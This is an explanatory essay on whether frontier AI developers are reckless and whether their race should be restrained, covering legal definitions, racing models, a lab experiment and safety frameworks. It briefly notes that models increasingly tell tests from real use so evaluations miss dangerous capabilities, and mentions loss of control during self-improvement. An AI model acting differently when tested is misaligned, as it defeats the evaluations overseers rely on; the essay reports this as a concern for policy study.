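# The case that AI developers are reckless and that competition between them should be constrained, and the strongest objections

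## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

A frontier developer, also called a lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has several more. Critics accuse these companies of recklessness, meaning that they knowingly take a substantial risk that the circumstances do not justify. Many of the critics blame race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster, or spend less on safety, because its rivals might. They want external restraint, meaning limits imposed by law or another outside authority. Since the summer of 2026 several heads of AI companies have said much the same about their own industry. Opponents answer that the critics exaggerate the danger, or that restraint would do more harm than good.

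"Developers are reckless" and "someone should constrain the competition between them" are different claims, and they rest on partly different grounds. Together they need five premises:

1. Frontier AI carries a risk of severe harm to third parties, people who neither build it nor chose to use it.
2. Developers know this.
3. Their precautions fall short of the risk.
4. Competition causes much of the shortfall.
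5. External restraint would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Each part can be wrong even if the others are right. The charge of recklessness depends on the first three. If developers do not know of the risk, they are negligent rather than reckless, but the case for rules is hardly weaker, because a careless company needs oversight as much as a callous one. If competition is not causing the shortfall, rules might still help, but the cause would be something else, such as overconfidence, and easing competition would not fix it. Someone could also think every developer is reckless and still oppose every bill in Congress because they think the bills would do more harm than the companies.

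One possible threshold for a "severe" risk comes from a draft bill that Anthropic has shown lawmakers. According to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the draft defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates risks that already cause documented harm, such as scams and blackmail, from others that remain uncertain but could be severe. Individual scams fall far below Anthropic's threshold, so the first premise depends more on judgements about what may happen than on a count of victims.

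Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This supports the second premise, since the companies knew of the possibility, but the added safeguards are some evidence against the third. It is hard to tell from outside whether the safeguards were enough, and it is getting harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous capability. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a developer's own policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a test finds one. Most such commitments remain voluntary.

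### What counts as reckless

"Reckless" has a fairly exact meaning in American criminal law, which can be borrowed without accusing anyone of a crime. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, has four grades of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation, considering the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the actor. A "person" in the Code can be a corporation. Oregon's definition of recklessness is nearly identical (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025).

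Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but the negligent person fails to notice it when he should have. A developer that honestly believes its model is harmless is therefore not reckless about it, even if the belief is badly wrong. Legal theorists use the term "opaque recklessness" for an intermediate case, in which someone knows that what he is doing is dangerous but never thinks through which harm he is risking. The Code has no category for this. A company that suspects its models are dangerous but does little to investigate would fit the description well.

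People can also be right to take a large risk knowingly. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes a 1955 example from the Code's Reporter, in which a surgeon performs an operation he knows is very likely to be fatal but reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless. Some developers defend themselves in a similar way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues as head of Anthropic that AI brings great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that a careful company in the field can lower the total risk. The comparison with surgery is imperfect in one respect, because the patient stands to gain from the operation and normally agrees to it, while nobody has asked the bystanders who bear the risk from AI.

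No formula settles such cases. The Reporter conceded that any statement of the final test begs the question, and that a jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation. People who agree on every fact about a developer may still disagree about whether it is reckless.

Still, the definition does divide the work. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains recklessness as a test with two prongs: awareness of the risk, which is a matter of what the defendant actually knew, and justification, which is a matter of what a reasonable person would have done. Add the fourth premise, about competition, and there are three questions to put to any developer's conduct:

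- Did the developer know of the risk?
- Were its precautions proportionate to the risk, given what it was trying to achieve?
- If they fell short, did rivalry cause the gap?

Test results and internal messages can often answer the first question. The last is the hardest because it depends on what the company would have done without rivals. Critics and developers also both tend to cite competition. A critic gives it as the reason a developer cut corners, and the developer gives it as a justification, arguing that a worse company would lead if it stopped.

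### Why rivals might take risks that neither wants

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model ready. Each can test it for six months or release it at once. The market is worth 100 in all. If both companies make the same choice they get 50 each, and if only one hurries, it gets 80 and the other 20. Suppose also that every untested release costs both companies 10, because an accident at one would frighten the customers of both. The companies then end up with these profits:

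| | B tests | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| A hurries | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B tests, A earns 70 by hurrying and 50 by testing. If B hurries, A earns 30 by hurrying and 10 by testing. A earns more by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both hurry and earn 30 when they could each have earned 50 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies cannot solve it by promising each other to test, because each gains by breaking the promise. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, solves it if someone enforces the rule, and leaves both companies richer.

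Suppose each untested release also causes an expected loss of 100 to people outside the two companies. The table omits this loss because neither company bears it. Economists call a loss that falls on someone other than whoever causes it an externality. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. Here it is 110 per untested release, of which the rival bears 10 and the public 100.

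The dilemma and the externality are separate problems. Suppose A has the whole market and an early release is still worth an extra 15 to it. A loses 10 through damage to its own business but still comes out 5 ahead, so it hurries. The public still loses 100, even though A has no competitor. Legal liability or a testing requirement would deal with this problem but ending the race would not, so the fourth premise needs its own evidence.

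If the damage that each untested release does to both companies rises from 10 to 40, testing becomes the better choice for each company whatever the other does. OpenAI places itself in the first case, where the damage is lower. In a memo of 30 November 2026, it argued for shared standards so that progress would not put more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage", and said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure and was arguing for rules it wants, so we don't know how much the pause set it back. It also credited competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. A rule that removed too much rivalry would put these benefits at risk.

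### Forms of restraint

"Regulation" covers proposals that have little in common. From weakest to strongest they run roughly as follows:

- Disclosure: developers must publish risk assessments and report serious incidents.
- Audits: outsiders check the developers' claims, in some versions as embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.
- Licensing or pre-release approval: a developer needs an authority's consent before it releases a model, or before it trains one.
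- Speed limits: development continues, with compulsory waits between steps.
- A pause: all frontier development stops for a time.
- An international agreement: several states hold their developers to the same limits.

The order is rough because an international agreement differs from the others in reach more than in strength. A treaty that only obliged governments to share incident reports would bind developers less than a strict national licence. The list also doesn't specify who would be in charge. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, mention a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American broker-dealers, but favour a new expert agency. They also describe a restriction that needed no new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked its export-control powers, and Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest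 models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks.

Speed limits, the least familiar item, are discussed here as a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, in which a system would design and develop its own successor without human help. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. The purpose is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping that growth permanently.

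Someone can support disclosure without supporting the measures further down the list. The case for disclosure depends very little on the five premises, because a person who cannot tell whether precautions fall short has a good reason to want the documents that would help settle it. The case for a pause depends on much more: that the danger outweighs the benefits a pause would delay, that developers elsewhere will not simply overtake, and that governments can enforce it. Amodei wants risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and an authority that can block training or release, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

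### Where the objections land

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, has attacked three of the case's premises. He disputes the first, that the risk is severe, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He challenges the fourth by asking the companies why they would need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He opposes the fifth by alleging regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to control. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that compliance brings fixed costs which large labs can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot.

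The challenge about permission is stronger than it looks, because competitive pressure evidently leaves a company some room to choose. OpenAI paused in September, and Anthropic says it has delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The obvious reply is that a company may slow down but can lose by doing so, as in the table above, where A drops from 30 to 10 if B does not follow. The dispute over the fourth premise is about how much room companies have.

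Amodei's position both supports and weakens the third and fourth premises. He calls the race to the bottom "very real", but says that companies also copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers, so rivalry can improve precautions. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, raises a more cynical objection to the second premise, that his warnings are a means to rules that would favour his company. If that were right, the warnings would be poor evidence that he believes in the danger, but the danger could still be real.

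The remaining objections are to the fifth premise. One is that delay postpones whatever medicines and growth AI would have brought. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, writes in *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards* that America is "in a race with China to innovate", and Hot Air adds that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American labs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that a government with wide power to shut down models would use it against companies it dislikes. Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no policy, warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. These are serious objections to particular laws, but even if they are all correct, they don't show that any developer is acting responsibly.

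In early December 2026 the American side of the dispute is moving to Congress, which has yet to pass the kind of law that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for on 30 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence), and a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development. Lawmakers have not agreed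 on preemption (whether a federal law should override state laws on the same subject). Trump, who can veto whatever they pass, resists anything that might hinder the industry and prefers "self-policing" under the voluntary accord that he and six company heads signed in September.

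## Models and laboratory experiments on racing

The two companies in the table above hurry because of the numbers chosen for the example. Economists and game theorists have built more detailed models to find out when that result holds, how large the effect might be and what would undo it. These models show which assumptions a race depends on, though they cannot show what a real company will do. Examining those assumptions matters most for the fourth premise, that competition causes much of the shortfall in precautions, because people often treat it as obvious.

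### An early model with a single winner

"Racing to the Precipice", published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a much-cited early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team. The model also includes enmity, a number for how much a team minds a rival winning.

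In an extreme case, each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster and can see how capable the others are. The runner-up will give up almost all its safety if that lets it win. The leader therefore cannot choose a safety level greater than its lead, or the runner-up will overtake it. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the lead averages one third, so the average risk of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the front two are usually closer together, so the lead averages one sixth and the average risk rises to 83 percent.

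Now suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety improves its chance of winning but makes the win more dangerous, and it stops cutting when the two effects balance. Two teams settle at a safety level of one half and five teams at one fifth, which gives risks of 50 and 80 percent. Both risks are lower than when the teams know each other's capabilities, because teams that know the race is close have a reason to take more risk.

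These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team takes everything, that more safety always means less speed, and that each team chooses once, without reacting to the others. They also depend on enmity, because a team that would be just as happy to see a careful rival win has no reason to skimp on safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the two ignorant teams choose full safety, because skill then affects who wins more than skimping on safety does. The assumption that teams choose only once is probably the least realistic for the AI industry, where companies watch each other for years and can change their approach.

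### When slowing down pays both firms

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster arrives, stays level or rises as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

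Before any disaster, firm i earns exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Its profit rises at the rate α with its own progress and falls at the rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β when they advance at the same pace.

Take two firms that start level, exactly on the threshold. If both race, profits grow at α − β but the firms run a growing risk. Fudenberg and Koh convert that risk into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much. If both pace, by moving at speed g along the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β) but there is no risk. Pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and saves it the effective hazard. It pays both firms at least as much as racing when

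effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Slowing down alone costs a firm more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing and reducing the firm's profits whatever the firm does. The gap between these two costs creates three regions. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3, so the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. "Stable" in the table means that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.

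| Effective hazard | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, in the middle region. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth 0.345 if both race and 0.400 if both pace, so both would be 16 percent better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, slightly less than if it had also raced. Neither firm wants to slow down first, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

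Unlike the companies in the prisoner's dilemma, each firm in the middle region prefers to pace if it is confident the other will too. A credible agreement might be enough without a regulator to punish cheating, because the prospect of a renewed race already discourages it. In the lowest region, the firms are better off racing and would not want a common rule, even an enforced one. The public might still want one, since the model counts only the two firms' losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for a common rule, as a firm in the middle region would, but a large company that wanted rules to keep out smaller ones would also ask for one.

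Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a smaller hazard is enough to make the firms hold back. But a leader that is already far above the threshold at the start keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree about it, but real executives don't. An executive who shares David Sacks's view that the danger is overblown would place his company in the lowest region and race without feeling trapped. Slowing that company down would require changing his estimate of the risk or overruling him.

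### Hidden progress and missing trust

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals may learn of a breakthrough months late. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that each firm sees the other's models only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then race for the length of the lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gains.

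Their formula extends the example above. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, and time is measured in units of how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61. At that limit, a cheating firm would be 0.30 units ahead when its rival found out, and would earn about 36 percent more than if the rival had kept level. A longer lag makes cheating worthwhile, so the agreement fails even though both firms would like to keep it. Pacing holds at any lag if the effective hazard is 1 or more, and fails however short the lag is if the effective hazard is below 0.5.

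Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. People usually defend audits as a way to catch unsafe models, but here they also let each company check that its rivals are keeping to the pace. If the industry is in the middle region, such audits could slow it down without any legal limit on speed, even though they are near the weak end of the list of restraints.

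In July, the same two economists had studied a harsher case in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. The paper starts from a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In this model, the danger comes only from developing new technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

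If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm would rather stop than go on, even if it believed its rival had just stopped. It knows that its rival will see it stop and prefer to stop too, so neither goes further. If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, a firm that stops first keeps losing ground, and remains exposed to a disaster, until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes a stable outcome, though outcomes in which both firms stop remain possible.

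Firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop under any terms. If this suspicion is strong enough, every stable outcome ends in disaster. Better monitoring can also make matters worse at first. In one numerical case, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two can still stop together on an agreed date if news of the other's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If news arrives faster, each firm is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop, and the agreement fails. Once the average delay drops below about 0.56, it becomes worthwhile for one firm to stop first and trust the other to follow.

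That result has limited reach, because a real company that pauses can start again. The September model allows for this, and in that model a shorter lag never hurts. But the July model fits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as dispersing a research team or cancelling a data centre. It also gives a reason to doubt that modest improvements in transparency will necessarily help.

### Putting numbers on the race

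Unlike the models above, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives figures, in months and probabilities, that can be compared with the AI industry. It has three competing labs and covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, while 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, would wipe out all three labs' stakes. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes earlier.

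When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research. The takeoff then takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs all followed the common rule that maximises their combined payoff, the takeoff would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5.8 percent.

The research share behind the 69 months is remarkably small. Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff, with his numbers put in, is

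2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1),

where T is the length in months and x is the percentage of computing power spent on capability research. The square root is there because he assumes diminishing returns: four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. If every lab halves its share from 50 to 25 percent, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.59, and T comes to 22.1 months. Halving the research delays the result by only four months, partly because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months whatever they do with it.

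Working backwards from 69 months, the formula gives a share of about 0.06 percent, which matches the figure Gan reports. The rule would require every lab to cut the share of its computing power that goes to capability research by a factor of more than 800. At first, that would be close to a halt. But by the end of the 69 months, the labs would own almost 2,900 times as much computing power as when they started, and 0.06 percent of it would be about three and a half times what a racing lab used for capability research on the first day.

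| Share spent on capability research by every lab | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 7.7% (best rule if the delay may not exceed a year) | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.06% (best rule with no deadline) | 69 months | 5.8% |

The third row is more relevant than the last to proposals such as Amodei's, which fall well short of a halt. A one-year delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, to 47 percent. The full rule would lower it by 69 points but take more than four times as much extra time. On these inputs, a moderate speed limit is worth having but does not make development safe.

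### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan's model is also the most direct attempt to divide the blame. He asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, because that is the monthly rate at which the labs discount future profits. (The percentages here measure hazard added up over the whole period.) A racing lab demands 8.3 percent, made up of three parts:

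- 0.25 points are the same discounting.
- 0.5 points are the hazard externality, since each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 points are the contest, because a lab that delays alone loses ground in the competition for the prize.

Gan's hazard externality is narrower than the one in the earlier example of two companies, because it includes only the harm that labs do to one another. A rule that also counted the public's losses would probably be stricter than his, but one that counted consumers' gains from better AI might be looser. Models of the tradeoff between growth and risk are meant to include both the losses and the gains.

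The 7.5 points are weaker evidence for the fourth premise than they look, because they come from the way Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing labs spend 50 percent on research, then solved for how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them choose that figure. He found that a year's head start would have to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. This sounds plausible, though nobody has measured it. If labs believed that the danger was far below 75 percent, they could move just as fast with no prize to win. The calculation shows that competition could explain a reckless pace among companies that know the risk, but it does not rule out overconfidence as the explanation.

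The contest's share of the added risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger it creates can pursue the prize more freely.

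The main inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as does the assumption that strict safety assessments would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan calls the result a scenario, and also tries a racing risk of 25 percent. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. (He discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says that he checked all of its output.)

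The model cannot reproduce the race if racing carries less than about an 11.8 percent chance of catastrophe. Below that level, impatience and the hazard externality alone push the labs past 50 percent, so no strength of contest makes them settle there. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those figures are not strictly comparable, since they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Still, a reader who thinks the danger is about that size cannot use this model to blame the race on the contest.

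The fit also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a lab that hurries spends less time exposed to it. Labs still go as fast as they can if the prize rewards speed as strongly as in the main case.

The most important assumption is that safety research is productive during the extra time. If it made no progress, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow them down. If it were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, racing labs would put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and face an 89 percent risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms likewise have no reason to wait unless the safety threshold keeps rising. Advocates of pacing therefore need evidence that safety research is advancing, as well as evidence of danger.

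### Fewer labs, and one lab acting alone

Gan finds, as Armstrong and his co-authors did, that extra competitors raise the risk. In his model, two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five labs, the share rises to 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. Gan assumes here that additional labs add danger only by making everyone go faster. If each lab also brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

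This result is awkward for critics who dislike both racing and concentrated power. Opponents of regulation fear that licensing would drive out smaller developers, but in this model that would lower the risk. The model leaves out prices and abuse of market power, so it cannot show whether the lower risk would justify the greater concentration of power.

The model does address Sacks's challenge that companies could slow down without anyone's permission. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. So a company that slows down alone does some good in this case. Whether its rivals slow down or speed up depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's business. With a smaller prize, rivals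 respond to a slight slowdown by going faster.

### What the White House Accord does in the model

Gan applies the same numbers to the September accord and concludes that it will not slow the race. The accord covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

Making labs work harder on safety might still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk while racing from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which cancels part of the benefit. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on research would lower the risk to 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, a faster race would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

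The 53.6 percent figure probably understates how much audits would help. A lab that spends 75 percent on capability and 25 percent on safety has nothing left to spend on its customers. Gan's labs can do this because the calculation leaves out their revenue from customers, but a real developer needs that revenue and could not speed up as much. Even with the full offset, the extra safety work removes 21 percentage points of risk, close to the 28 removed by a one-year delay.

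Gan's conclusion about speed also depends on a simplifying assumption that labs choose one research share for the whole period and never react to what they learn about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms do react, and outside evaluators who reveal hidden progress can sustain pacing without a rule on speed. The results differ because only in the second model can labs respond to what audits reveal about their rivals. Gan points out that the accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings. If rivals never see those findings, his pessimism about the accord's effect on speed seems justified, but an accord that shared them could have a different effect.

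### Models in which rivalry helps

Competition does not make AI more dangerous in every model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one AI provider that sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. A chatbot that insults people or gives bad legal advice loses the agency money and damages its reputation. An agency that spends more on preventing this lowers its costs and takes business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profits.

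In both Tsoy's market and Gan's race, a company gains by taking business from others, even when the industry as a whole gains less. A firm takes that business by being safer in Tsoy's model and by being faster in Gan's. The difference is in who bears the losses from an accident. Losses from the chatbot's mistakes fall on the travel agency itself, and fairly soon. A lab in Gan's model shares the losses from a catastrophe with its rivals, and it may receive the commercial reward for speed first. Amodei's claim that companies copy each other's safety practices to win customers fits Tsoy's model well, at least for faults that customers can see.

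Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so his result does not rebut the first premise. His main model also has only one AI provider, so the result concerns competition among the firms that buy AI. The provider may spend too little on safety because it cannot charge its customers for the full value of safer AI. A legal minimum raises safety in his model, though a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

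Gan's own exception is more surprising. If every lab immediately published its findings about capability, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to, because both causes of the race would disappear. No lab could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab that sped up would bear the full increase in danger.

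Nothing in the industry today resembles this. Developers that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually keep much of the underlying research private. Even a short delay in publishing restores part of the head start. Gan also notes that foreign competitors would read the findings, an effect his model leaves out. The catastrophe he models is developers losing control of their own systems, but publication could increase a different danger, that someone deliberately uses the findings to do harm. The result is useful mainly because it shows that secrecy helps create a race.

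### What people did when they played the race

All these models assume that decision-makers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in the companies' position. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

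Players who won or tied could still lose everything if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which they had done so, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. The rules strongly rewarded choosing Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the prize. In the harshest version, that player had a 10 percent risk of losing everything and an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 for each player if neither ever chose Unsafe.

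Fernández Domingos and Han publicly preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction was correct, and the difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions was almost exactly zero.

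The researchers added the 10 percent version later, in a second round of recruitment. Its participants chose Unsafe more often than those in the other two versions, judging by the signs of the paper's statistics, although one figure caption has the reverse. So people may respond when the personal cost rises from slight to serious, but not when it rises further.

The findings in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data, so they are more likely to be due to chance. The main regression covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Its clearest result was that people copied their rivals. In the simpler versions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The result held in every version of that regression, but it was weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers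 had preregistered, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed version of the regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This effect was barely significant when the regression accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). In the simpler versions, players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment is therefore a poor basis for arguing that a developer that falls behind will neglect safety.

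The finding about copying is more useful because it resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms hold back as long as others do. It suggests that if one company visibly rushes, others could follow, and perhaps they would also follow one that showed restraint. But the players were members of the public competing for small sums, whereas chief executives answer to boards and investors.

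Two features of the design limit what the experiment can add to the case against developers. First, a player who gambled and lost harmed nobody else. People might be more careful with strangers' lives than with their own winnings, or less careful because they would not bear the loss. Second, every participant faced a rival under the same rules. Without a version in which people developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show how much of their risk-taking came from competition.

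## What developers promised and what they did

A game played for small prizes cannot show how a frontier developer behaves, but since 2023 developers have published policies on dangerous capabilities, revised them and explained the revisions. This record is relevant to the third premise, that precautions fall short of the risk, and to the fourth, because OpenAI and Anthropic both take their rivals' behaviour into account in their safety rules.

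### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous (the threshold), tests new models for it, and promises certain safeguards for any model that has it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open up new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing such a model, since it could do damage before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide.

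Thresholds leave a lot to judgement. For now, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) counts a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Deciding that requires forecasting how the model would affect research, which is harder than reading a test score. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research ability. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

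In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Omitting them can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but this was a self-assessment.

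### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI said in its framework of April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It attached four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's, although OpenAI did not specify.

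OpenAI presented this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and gave little further explanation. A reasonable argument for it is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But every developer can make this argument, and if each roughly matches the weakest safeguards on the market, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them. The third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

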